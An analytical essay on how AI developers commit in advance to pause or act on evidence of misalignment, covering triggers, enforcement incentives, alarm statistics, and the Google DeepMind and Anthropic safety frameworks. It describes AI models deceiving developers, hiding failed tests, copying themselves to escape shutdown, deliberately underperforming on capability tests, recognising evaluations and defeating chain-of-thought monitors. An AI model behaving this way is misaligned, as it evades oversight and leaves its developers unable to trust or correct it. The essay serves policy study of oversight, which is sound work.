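# Committing in advance to act on evidence of AI misalignment: triggers, contracts and enforcement

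## What a promise to respond consists of

Companies that build advanced AI systems have promised to stop, delay, disclose or repair if one of their systems turns out to be dangerous. Some of these promises concern misalignment, in which an AI system has aims or acts in ways that its developers did not intend and would not approve. Examples range from a coding agent that hides failed tests from its supervising engineers to, more seriously, one that copies itself to an outside server to escape a shutdown. The promise is usually an if-then commitment, in which the developer names a condition in advance and says what it will do if that condition is met. The first company policy built on such commitments appeared in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve developers had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests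 AI models for dangerous abilities. These policies are generally called safety frameworks, though each company has its own title for its document.

### Eight elements of one promise

In its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), as quoted by METR, Microsoft promised that if it identified "a risk we cannot sufficiently mitigate", it would halt both development and deployment "until the point at which mitigation practices evolve to meet the risk". The company repeated this almost word for word in its entry for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, under which companies describe how they manage AI risk. Any promise of this kind has eight elements, although the promisor may leave some unspecified.

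| Element | Question | Microsoft's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What condition sets off the action? | A risk that Microsoft cannot sufficiently mitigate |
| Evidence | What findings count? | Microsoft's assessments of its models |
| Judge | Who decides that the condition has come about? | Microsoft |
| Action | What must the promisor do? | Pause development and deployment |
| Deadline | How soon? | None in the sentence |
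| Condition for resuming | When may work start again? | When mitigation has caught up with the risk |
| Rule for amendment | Who may change the promise? | Microsoft revises its own framework |
| Enforcer and penalty | Who can compel the action, and what does a breach cost? | None in the sentence |

Microsoft gives the most detail on how it gathers evidence. It tests a model during pre-training (the long initial stage in which the model learns from a mass of data), again when pre-training ends, and again before deployment. It repeats the tests at least every six months to catch gains from later refinements. If a model shows frontier-level ability, testers assess it more deeply by fine-tuning it, connecting it to tools and trying to draw out the most it can do. They then rate it low, medium, high or critical on three abilities: helping to make weapons of mass destruction, attacking computer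 systems, and working autonomously at an expert's level.

The other elements are weaker. A high or critical rating leads first to further review and more safeguards. Safeguards are measures that limit a model's potential for harm, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use, restricting access and protecting its weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model) from theft. The pause comes only if those measures fall short, so the trigger depends on the word "sufficiently", which two honest people at the company could interpret differently. Microsoft can also change the text, and it issued a further version of the framework in February 2026.

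The eight elements are a more detailed version of an older list. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asked for five components: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. METR put both outside verification and orderly amendment under accountability, and had no separate heading for deadlines or penalties.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed twelve developers' frameworks and found commitments so vague that outsiders could hardly predict what a company would do or tell afterwards whether it had complied. Under the paper's criteria, a company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54 per cent, three times the current median.

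### What a developer pauses

A pause is a temporary halt, which can apply to training, internal use or release. If a developer halts training, the model gains no further ability. If it halts internal use, its own staff and automated systems stop running the model. If it halts only release, customers don't get the model, but work on it continues in-house.

Holding back release protects the public from customers who would misuse a model. It does much less about a model that acts against its developers' intentions, because such a model can do damage from within the company, where it may have access to code and computers that customers never see. In 2023, METR wrote that a developer that could not stop its model from helping with bioweapons would have to refrain from deploying it, "including internally". METR later gave two reasons for halting training. Thieves might steal the weights of a poorly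 guarded model, and some faults, such as a model pretending, while its developers watch, to share their aims, can only be found and corrected during training.

METR counted nine frameworks, out of twelve, with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. Amazon and xAI had conditions only for halting deployment, while NVIDIA and the coding company Magic had them only for halting development. Meta had both at different levels of danger, with "high" risk barring release and "critical" risk stopping development. G42, a developer based in the United Arab Emirates, would restrict deployment if it lacked the necessary deployment safeguards and pause further development if it lacked the necessary security.

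### Karnofsky's case for if-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea in 2023, described it at length in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. In his template, if an AI model has capability X, which he called a tripwire, then risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs more time to implement them.

In his worked example, a malicious person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The tripwire is a model's ability to coach that person to a substantial chance (Karnofsky suggested more than 10 per cent) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. A developer with such a model may deploy it only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. If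 the developer can meet neither condition, it should not deploy or keep the model.

Nobody can test for this directly, because the experiment would require novices to make and release weapons. Developers instead set easier tasks, such as questions in biology and chemistry, reasoning that a model that fails these would be little help with a real weapon. If the model passes, the developer can no longer rule the capability out, but hasn't shown that the model has it. Karnofsky therefore allowed for a buffer, so that the promised action can start when tests suggest that the tripwire is near.

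Karnofsky argued that people who disagree about AI risk would sign up to the same commitment because they expect different things from it. Those who think the capability is imminent expect strong safeguards soon, while those who think it is remote or impossible expect the developer to run some tests and otherwise carry on as before. METR had pitched the idea in 2023 both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry, and the publication Transformer called it "a worldview-agnostic approach".

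The argument needs a test that both camps trust, and METR itself said the bargain works only if the evaluations are accurate enough. Karnofsky conceded that developers will probably never be able to rule out a tripwire capability entirely, so anyone who thinks the danger is huge and near may find every such scheme too lax. He noted that others doubt it is ever useful to weigh pros and cons in advance. The agreement may also be weaker than it looks, because it holds while the condition is hypothetical and each camp expects a different outcome. Once a test detects the capability, anyone with a financial stake in the model has a reason to dispute the test.

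### Why a developer may break a sincere promise

A promise to pause is cheap to make before the alarm. Suppose a company estimates a one in twenty chance that the trigger will ever fire, and expects the promised pause to cost $10 million. The promise then has an expected cost of $500,000, and the company gains goodwill when it announces it. If the trigger fires, the company faces the full $10 million and has already received much of the goodwill.

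A developer that looks only to its own interest will keep the promise if

C ≤ S + R + qP

where C is the cost of acting (lost sales, idle staff, ground lost to rivals), S is the developer's own benefit from the added safety, R is the reputation it saves by keeping its word, q is the chance that someone establishes a breach, and P is the penalty that follows.

As an invented example, suppose C is $10 million, S is $3 million, R is $2 million, P is $8 million and q is one quarter. In millions, the right-hand side, S + R + qP, is 3 + 2 + 2 = 7, which is less than 10, so the developer breaks its promise. If an outside evaluator would probably notice the breach, and q rises to three quarters, the sum becomes 3 + 2 + 6 = 11 and the developer pauses. With q still at one quarter, a penalty of $20 million would be just enough, since 3 + 2 + 5 = 10. The original penalty and q would also be enough if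 the main rival stopped too and this cut C to $6 million, because the original sum of 7 would then exceed C.

Sincerity affects S, because people who care about harm to strangers will value safety more than the company's financial interest alone would justify. Still, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the *International AI Safety Report*, developers currently bear only part of the potential costs of the risks they create. S also depends on whether the developer believes the alarm. METR worried in 2023 about evaluations that constantly raise false alarms, and a company with a launch date has a strong incentive to think an alarm is false. Dismissing a real alarm in this way seems the most likely way for a sincere promise to fail.

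The eight elements affect the other terms. A long pause with a demanding condition for resuming raises C. A vague trigger, or a judge paid by the company, lowers q, because outsiders cannot establish a breach if they cannot determine what the promise means. Freedom to amend the promise lowers q further, because a company that rewrites the promise in time never breaches it. Without an enforcer, P is zero, and the developer in the example has 5 to weigh against its 10.

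Competition raises C, and METR foresaw that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones pressed ahead. It proposed letting a developer continue scaling up its models if it believed that others' continued scaling posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted the other ways of preventing them. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky called such provisions escape clauses. Without one, a promise could hand the lead to the least careful company. But an escape clause releases developers when competition is close, which is when they lose most by pausing and the promise is most needed. METR's version at least makes using the clause embarrassing, which preserves some of R. Karnofsky's sample wording, which lets a company drop its commitments if a non-adhering rival is close to building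 more capable models, requires no such admission.

There is little evidence on how well companies keep voluntary promises. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of earlier voluntary commitments that found uneven fulfilment, and they note that no standardised external audits of the frameworks exist. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the watchdog group The Midas Project reports a consistent pattern in which commitments seem to give way when they conflict with shipping a model. A group that looks for violations will tend to find them, so its tally is a poor guide to how often companies comply. Bengio and colleagues also report that several developers applied heightened safeguards as a precaution in 2025, either because they could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold or because they saw early warning alerts. That counts in favour of the frameworks,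 though adding safeguards to a model that still goes on sale is a much smaller response than a pause.

### Capability, behaviour and incident triggers

Nine of the twelve frameworks that METR compared set capability thresholds, which are triggers based on what a model is able to do. OpenAI's framework, for example, provides for halting further development when a model reaches "Critical" capability and the company has not yet specified adequate safeguards. Such a trigger can fire before any harm occurs. Because it does not depend on the model's aims, a perfectly obedient model could set it off, while a misaligned model of modest ability would not.

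A behaviour trigger depends on what people have seen a model do, such as deceiving its developers. xAI's framework makes it a condition of deployment that the model's dishonesty rate on MASK, an honesty benchmark, is below 50%. That threshold is precise, but a model that lied in 49 cases out of 100 would pass. Behaviour triggers are the type most closely tied to misalignment itself, but they depend on the model behaving in tests as it would elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

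An incident trigger depends on an event in the world, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's network. Such an event usually has a victim and often leaves a log, so outsiders have a better chance of establishing that it happened. But the promised action comes after the damage. It may also be unclear whether misalignment caused the event, since a person could have directed the agent or engineers could have set up a test carelessly.

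### Ways of binding oneself

A developer that only publishes a policy stakes little more than its reputation on it. If it writes the promise into its corporate charter, the promise becomes part of the rules under which its directors govern. A contract gives another party the right to sue. An agreement among rivals makes stopping less of a disadvantage, because a company loses less ground when its competitors have stopped too. A statute lets a public authority impose penalties. It can also make a voluntary policy binding, as California's SB 53 does by requiring large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

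People who favour if-then commitments disagree about which of these to use. Transformer distinguished between those who would leave the promises voluntary, those who would have governments require companies to write and keep their own, and those who would have governments write them. It sided with the second group, arguing that companies under competitive pressure will ignore promises nobody makes them keep, and that too little is yet known about dangerous capabilities to fix particular tripwires in law. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities either. He saw them as prototypes, and in 2024 he thought that in about two years the practices might be mature enough for lawmakers to turn into regulation.

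## Google DeepMind's framework and the problem of defining evidence of misalignment

The Frontier Safety Framework, a policy from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, includes a trigger aimed at misalignment itself. The first version, published in May 2024, dealt mainly with misuse, in which people use a model to do harm. The second, published in February 2025, addressed deceptive alignment, which Google DeepMind (2025) described as the risk that an autonomous system deliberately undermines human control. It proposed to monitor for when a model becomes capable of basic instrumental reasoning, which means working out the steps that lead to a goal. For a misaligned model, one such step might be to hide what it is doing.

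### The levels and what they require

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (September 2025) defines two levels of instrumental reasoning. A model reaches Level 1 when it has enough situational awareness and stealth that, without extra safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting the model runs in, and stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches Level 2 when it has so much of both that the company "cannot detect or rule out" the same danger even by monitoring the model's outputs, including any scratchpad where it writes its reasoning.

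The framework attached few consequences to reaching either level. Google DeepMind said it might, at Level 1, run an automated monitor over the model's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers) when staff used the model for high-stakes work. For Level 2, it offered only research still in progress. It called the levels illustrative and gave no criteria for deciding whether a model that had reached either one was safe enough to use.

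Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that version 3.0 of the policy now addressed misaligned models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. The new protections applied when a model reached either of two levels of ability in AI research, whether or not it had resisted control. A model reached the first if its use had substantially accelerated AI progress, and the second if it could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. Flynn and colleagues reasoned that Google would probably use such models in its own AI development, where undirected action could do harm. The company would therefore review a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) before releasing such a model or using it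 in-house on a large scale. A model that resisted shutdown clumsily, but could neither evade basic oversight nor speed up research, would not have met any of the levels.

Google DeepMind published the latest version, *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1*, in April 2026. Its Stealth and Situational Awareness Tracked Capability Level repeats Level 1 almost word for word, but it has no counterpart to Level 2. Google uses Tracked Capability Levels for risks of significant harm and Critical Capability Levels, such as those for AI research, for risks of severe harm.

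Once a model reaches the tracked level, Google will periodically assess the remaining risk from misalignment, including the risk from high-risk internal uses such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research. If it finds that risk unacceptable, it will add safeguards such as chain-of-thought monitoring. Google must accept the remaining risk before it releases the model to the public or puts it to high-risk internal use, but it does not promise to pause training or other development in the meantime. Google requires a safety case, and says it aims to share information with governments, only at a critical level.

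Google can accept a model at the tracked level if it judges either that its safeguards have reduced the risk enough or that the model is very unlikely to have the propensities (tendencies to act in certain ways) that would make it dangerous.

### What Google found in Gemini 4 Argon

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) still described the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. Eleven months later, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devoted a long chapter to loss of control, with separate assessments of the tracked level, the overall risk and the model's alignment. In the summary, which the AI blogger Zvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google wrote that it could not rule out the unmitigated model "approaching" the tracked level.

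That falls short of a finding that Argon has reached the level. The level begins where Google cannot rule out a serious loss of control, and Google said only that it could not rule out that Argon was near that point. These two layers of uncertainty make it hard for an outsider to tell whether the trigger has been met. Google built a platform to monitor its AI agents and respond to what they do, carried out the wider risk assessment, and went ahead with the launch. Acting when a model may only be near the level is the sort of buffer that Karnofsky recommended, and it counts in the policy's favour that Google looked for the capability and reported an uncomfortable answer.

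### Why the trigger depends on ability

Google DeepMind's levels are capability triggers. Flynn and colleagues, however, described them as warning levels for when a model "starts to think deceptively", which would be a behaviour trigger. The two kinds of trigger are easy to confuse but have very different uses.

One argument for a capability trigger is that a misaligned model would need two abilities to do serious harm. It would have to understand its situation well enough to know when and how to act, and it would have to get past whoever was watching. If it clearly lacks either ability, its developer can call it safe for now without settling what its aims are. Ability is also easier to test than aims. Engineers can set a task, such as slipping a hidden fault past a reviewer, give the model as much help as possible and see whether it succeeds. No comparable test exists for aims, since models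 with good and bad aims may behave identically for months. A capability trigger also gives a warning before the model does any harm.

But the argument only works while models fail the capability tests. Once a model passes them, the developer has to assess how it tends to behave, a question the capability trigger had let the developer postpone. In version 3.1, a capability sets off the trigger, and evidence of good propensities can then clear the model. A model that reaches the capability level is good at reading its surroundings and evading oversight, so its good behavior under observation is weaker evidence than the same behavior from a less capable model.

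Capability tests have a related weakness, because a model could fail one on purpose. Google's report on Argon includes a section on deliberate underperformance in the tests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Deliberate failure is a particular problem for tests of stealth, because a model that failed one on purpose would be using the ability the test is meant to detect.

### Behaviour that has two explanations

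A developer that wants a behaviour trigger has to decide which behaviour counts. Google DeepMind wrote in a blog post, quoted in Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026), that most events its monitors flag involve no adversarial intent and more often come from misread instructions or overeagerness to achieve the user's goal. An agent that deletes a database because it misunderstood a request leaves much the same log as one that deletes it to hide what it did.

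Good behaviour can be ambiguous too. Zvi quotes an output in which Argon rejected a way of tampering with a compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run) because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". The model refrained, so a trigger based on acts would not fire, but one based on reasons might, since fear of exposure is a poor reason for honesty in a system that may one day work unobserved. However, the line could simply reflect the many published papers about deceptive AI on which such models train.

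One option is to define the trigger by what the model does, not by its motives. In an invented example, a developer promises to suspend internal use of a model within a day if, in ordinary work, the model alters or disables its own activity logs on two occasions after being told not to, and a second team can reproduce the behavior. Outsiders with access to the records could check each part of that commitment. However, a model could undermine its developer in some unlisted way without triggering the suspension. A broader phrase such as "attempts to deceive its developers" would cover more cases, but it would also give a company with a launch date more room to dispute whether the trigger had been met.

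The promise also needs to specify how severe an event must be to trigger action. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out a scale whose Level 5 is a fundamental compromise of control in which corrective measures no longer work. A promise to correct the model at that point would be worthless, so a useful trigger has to be set well below Level 5, among events that are common and mostly innocent. Governments have not settled the question either, and RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* reports that no clear thresholds exist for when a loss of control incident should set off an emergency response.

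### Tests that the model recognises

Models are getting better at telling tests from real use, which further weakens behaviour triggers. The AI developer Anthropic examined transcripts from its main behavioural tests of Claude Mythos Preview, one of its 2026 models. In about 29 per cent of these transcripts, the model privately considered that it might be in a test, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The share was much higher in the scenarios most relevant here, such as those on resistance to shutdown and on highly autonomous tasks.

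Even that figure may miss some cases. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* quotes Anthropic's finding that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, could often tell an evaluation from real use without saying so. The model had improved on its predecessor on the measure that counts only stated suspicion, so a developer relying on that measure would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. Zvi reports that Argon is much more aware of being tested than earlier Gemini models, and that the evidence is mixed on how much this distorts the results.

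When a model suspects a test, its good behaviour mostly shows how it acts when it thinks it is being tested. This makes a clean result less informative, though none of this evidence shows that the models behave worse when they think nobody is testing them. Misbehaviour is still as informative when the model suspects a test, perhaps more so. A promise to pause on bad test results will therefore miss some of the models it is meant to catch.

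Developers hoped to get around this by reading the chain of thought, which would reveal any plan a model wrote down. Google finds this monitoring one of its most effective techniques, and avoids training models against the monitors so that they do not learn to write innocent-looking reasoning. According to Zvi's account of the safety report, Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but Argon can often defeat the monitoring when it has a motive to, with somewhat worse performance on hard tasks. That drop in performance is reassuring, because serious sabotage would presumably be a hard task, but it may shrink as models learn to do more without writing anything down. Level 2 in version 3.0 of the framework was meant for models that a monitor could no longer be relied on to catch from their outputs. Google had dropped that level six months before it reported these results.

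### What an alarm is worth

Even a good test gives weak evidence when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that 2 per cent of models are dangerously misaligned, and that a test catches 80 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. (All three figures are invented.) Among 10,000 models, 200 are misaligned and the test flags 160 of them. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 harmless ones. The chance that a flagged model is misaligned is therefore

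160 / (160 + 490) ≈ 25%

so three alarms in four are false. The result depends heavily on the starting figure, which nobody knows. If one model in a thousand were misaligned, an alarm would mean a chance of under 2 per cent, and if one in ten were, 64 per cent.

If the developer runs a second test on the 650 flagged models, just as accurate as the first and independent of it, the test will flag on average 128 of the 160 misaligned models and 24.5 of the 490 harmless ones. The chance that a model flagged twice is misaligned is therefore 128 / 152.5, or about 84 per cent. But a developer that waits for both alarms before acting will miss 72 of the 200 misaligned models instead of 40.

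Whether 25 per cent is enough to act on depends on what each mistake costs. Let F be the cost of pausing a harmless model and M the net cost of failing to pause a misaligned one. If p is the chance that the model is misaligned, pausing is worthwhile when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which is the same as

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the developer should pause when the probability of misalignment is above 50 per cent. If a miss is nine times as bad, it should pause above 10 per cent, and a single alarm is more than enough evidence to do so.

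| Evidence so far | Chance of misalignment | Pause if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| One test, no alarm | 0.4% | 233 times a false alarm |
| No test yet | 2% | 49 times |
| One alarm | 25% | 3 times |
| Two independent alarms | 84% | one fifth |

People can therefore agree on what a test result shows and still disagree about pausing. Someone who considers a miss a thousand times as bad as a false alarm would pause even a model that had just passed its test, and no realistic improvement in testing would change their mind soon.

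A developer that bears only part of the harm will also set the bar too high. If a miss is ten times as bad for society as a false alarm, the right level for acting is a probability of about 9 per cent, and one alarm should be enough. If the developer bears only a fifth of that harm but all of the loss from a pause, a miss is only twice as bad for it as a false alarm, so it will act at 33 per cent and wait for the second alarm. This is a reason to fix the level in advance and to give somebody other than the developer a say in it.

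The figure of 84 per cent also assumes that the two tests err independently, which may well be untrue of tests from the same laboratory. Suppose both misclassify the same innocent habit as concealment, so that half of the harmless models that set off the first test also set off the second. Both tests then flag 128 misaligned models and 245 harmless ones, so a model flagged by both has a 34 per cent chance of being misaligned, compared with 25 per cent after one alarm. If the tests always agree, the chance stays at 25 per cent.

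Shared blind spots matter at least as much. If the two tests were independent, only 8 of the 200 misaligned models would pass both. But if a model that recognises one test also recognises the other, all 40 that passed the first will pass the second, and the second result will give the developer no good reason for more confidence. A second check that uses a different kind of evidence, such as logs of real use read by a separate team, adds much more than repeating the first test with new questions.

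### The argument for retroactive commitments

Some people want to apply if-then commitments retroactively. They ask what a careful person would have written in 2020, and suggest something like a promise that if an AI system seems to deceive its developers or feign agreement with their aims, development will halt until safety researchers agree on a remedy and developers carry it out. Models have since done these things, or come close, but developers have mostly carried on, and behaviour that would once have caused alarm has become familiar. Proponents argue that developers should now do what they would have promised then, even if a model only looks potentially dangerous.

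The usual reply is that the early signs came from contrived tests. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), a news report on version 3.0, noted that models had plotted and deceived "at least in test scenarios". Engineers often build these scenarios to draw out the worst a model can do, so the results are little guide to how often a model would behave that way in ordinary work. In terms of the calculation above, such a test has a high rate of false alarms. If it flagged 40 per cent of harmless models and 80 per cent of dangerous ones, an alarm would raise the chance of misalignment only from 2 to about 4 per cent.

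The objection that a test was contrived is a good one when the trigger is a behaviour, and California's SB 53 builds it into its definition of a "critical safety incident", which excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it. The objection fails when the trigger is a capability, because contrived tests are the normal way to measure an ability, and a model that has successfully deceived its testers is plainly able to deceive. A developer that keeps capability triggers therefore cannot dismiss such results as contrived. The objection has also been harder to make since 2026, when AI agents broke into the systems of real organisations.

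A weakness of the retroactive argument is that anyone who drafts the 2020 commitment today knows what has happened since and can choose wording that fits. A real drafter in 2020 might have required deception in ordinary use, or a demonstrated risk of severe harm, and then much less of the later evidence would have triggered the commitment. The condition for resuming is also very demanding. Safety researchers may never agree on a remedy, and developers have the most reason to break a promise when it requires an open-ended halt. The argument works better as a warning about habituation, which a developer can guard against by writing down beforehand what would alarm it. If a company has already published such a text and later replaced it, critics can cite the original instead of imagining a commitment.

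### A company as its own judge

Google decides whether a model has reached the tracked level and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In version 3.1, it leaves the decision about risk to "the appropriate governance function" and does not say who sits on it. A member of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, welcomed the tracked levels in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* as a way to manage risks earlier. But they called the definition of the stealth level "notably vague" and found it unclear which evaluations would determine whether a model had reached it. They also asked who can block a deployment and what happens when Google's teams disagree. Outside experts may take part, but Google has not committed to when they would be involved or what they would see.

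Outsiders can only check a developer's safety assessment if the developer publishes it. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report, which Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) described as an apparent violation of promises made to the US government and at an international summit. Disclosure has improved a great deal since then, and the report on Argon is 217 pages long. But Zvi found that it often gave scores without the information needed to interpret them. He also sees all the large developers moving towards holistic assessment, in which a company runs many tests and then forms an overall view. He thinks the practical decisions have been reasonable so far, but that the method would fail completely at a company that ran the tests without taking them seriously.

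The problem extends well beyond Google. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in established industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a supporting quotation and reasoning for each score. The totals ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic.

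The researchers assessed triggers under risk analysis and evaluation. They wanted developers to pair each measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard of protection, and to commit to pausing if they could not meet that standard. The median score in this area was 17 per cent. A developer that adopted all its peers' best practices would still have scored only 39 per cent, the lowest such ceiling of the four areas examined. Every developer scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because words like "severe" and "acceptable" were not tied to measurable conditions.

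Risk treatment, which covers safeguards and continuous monitoring against the thresholds, scored slightly better, with a median of 21 per cent and a ceiling of 54. The researchers found measures against loss of control especially undeveloped. Companies typically described open research questions, as Google DeepMind did for its Level 2. The gap between median and ceiling was widest in governance, where the median was 20 per cent and the ceiling 75. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero for involving internal auditors. Since some companies already do much better on governance, the rest could copy them without waiting for advances in the science of testing.

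The scores measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do, and another team would score some criteria differently. Aviation and nuclear power developed their standards over decades of accidents and regulation, so low scores for a young industry are not very surprising. The researchers also found commitments that had weakened over time without clear justification, which is harder to excuse. They argued that outsiders need a log of changes, with reasons, to tell whether a company is honestly adapting its commitments or retreating from them. The change log Google published with version 3.1 records that the company merged its exploratory work on misalignment into another category, but doesn't mention that it removed Level 2.

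## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has published nine versions of its safety framework, more than any other developer, and keeps the old ones online. Anyone can therefore trace the promise to pause from when the company made it to when it withdrew it, and compare the wording with what Anthropic did in between.

### The pledge of 2023

Anthropic released the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restates its central promise as "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless Anthropic had safety and security measures that would keep the risks below acceptable levels. Anthropic later said it had made this commitment regardless of whether other developers would do the same.

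Anthropic tied the promise to AI Safety Levels, which it modelled on the biosafety standards of American laboratories. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), a Spanish-language account of reporting by Bloomberg, explains how the levels worked by early 2025. A level 2 model could give instructions for biological weapons, but not reliably or in more detail than a web search. A level 3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make or use such a weapon. If a model reached level 3 before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic was to weaken the model or postpone its release.

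One trigger in the first version, a model's ability to replicate and adapt autonomously, was closer to misalignment. This roughly means copying itself and staying running without human help. In 2024 Anthropic downgraded the trigger to a "checkpoint", which leads to more testing but does not itself require stronger safeguards. The company had concluded that the abilities it first had in mind did not require level 3 protection.

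Anthropic kept the power to amend the policy. Under the current rule, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy) propose changes, and the board approves them. The board consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in the company, but the Trust cannot veto amendments.

### Nine versions

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
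|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaced fixed tests with a general argument that a model is well short of a threshold; downgraded the autonomy trigger |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added thresholds; dropped the promise to define the next safety level in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that level 3 security must withstand |
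| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite; dropped the unilateral pledge |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Redefined the threshold for automated AI research; confirmed that Anthropic may pause when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Redefined the threshold for automated AI research again; narrowed the group of staff who must receive unredacted risk reports |

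Anthropic's version history still listed 3.4 as the latest version of the policy in mid-November 2026. Later that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced new safety measures in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called them first steps that Anthropic hoped to formalise over time, so they did not amend the policy, and version 3.4 is still the one to use in December.

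When Anthropic introduced version 2.0 of the policy, it admitted that it had not fully followed version 1.0. It had finished its latest round of evaluations three days late, and some of them lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses had put no one at much risk, which seems right, and it deserves credit for disclosing them. But it dealt with two of them by relaxing the rules, extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six and dropping the fixed margin.

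### The level 3 safeguards of 2025

In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. Amodei postponed the launch under the policy, even though rivals were hurrying to release their own models and he was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He called the decision to postpone painful, according to Infobae. After almost a week of tests, the staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. The week's delay was a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended halt that the policy could have required.

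That May, evaluators found that a new model, Claude Opus 4, might be able to help novices make biological weapons, and it became the first Anthropic model to trigger level 3 safeguards, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported. These safeguards include classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), controls on which trusted users may bypass the classifiers, rewards for outsiders who find ways around them, and tighter security. Anthropic applied the safeguards and released the model. This followed Karnofsky's template for cases where the mitigations are ready in time, so no pause was needed.

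Obsolete pointed out that Anthropic had let another promise lapse. In 2023 the company had committed to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3, so that it would know in advance which warning signs to look for. When Opus 4 came out, Anthropic had published capability thresholds for level 4 but not the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised alongside them. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and referred to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic recorded the decision to drop the commitment in its changelog under version 2.1, two months before the release of Opus 4, and gave as its reason that capability thresholds do not fall naturally into levels.

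Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to address misalignment directly if a model crossed one threshold, AI R&D-4, a level of ability in automating AI research. It had to identify the most pressing risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had dealt with them. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but added that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks later.

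### What replaced the pledge

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic calls these recommendations its "north star" but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

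The difference is clearest in the entry on misalignment. The threshold is met when a company relies heavily on AI systems that have wide access to sensitive assets and can act independently and deceptively enough that they could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic long-term effects. Anthropic recommends that any developer in this position make a strong argument that its systems will not do so. Anthropic itself promises to describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk. It also expects to meet the standard it recommends for the industry, but does not guarantee this, partly because models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. Anthropic is therefore obliged to report when there is evidence of misalignment, but it decides for itself whether to stop.

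An appendix on competitors still contains a promise to delay. It applies only to what Anthropic calls a highly capable model. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because of automated research. If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed to get that argument, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

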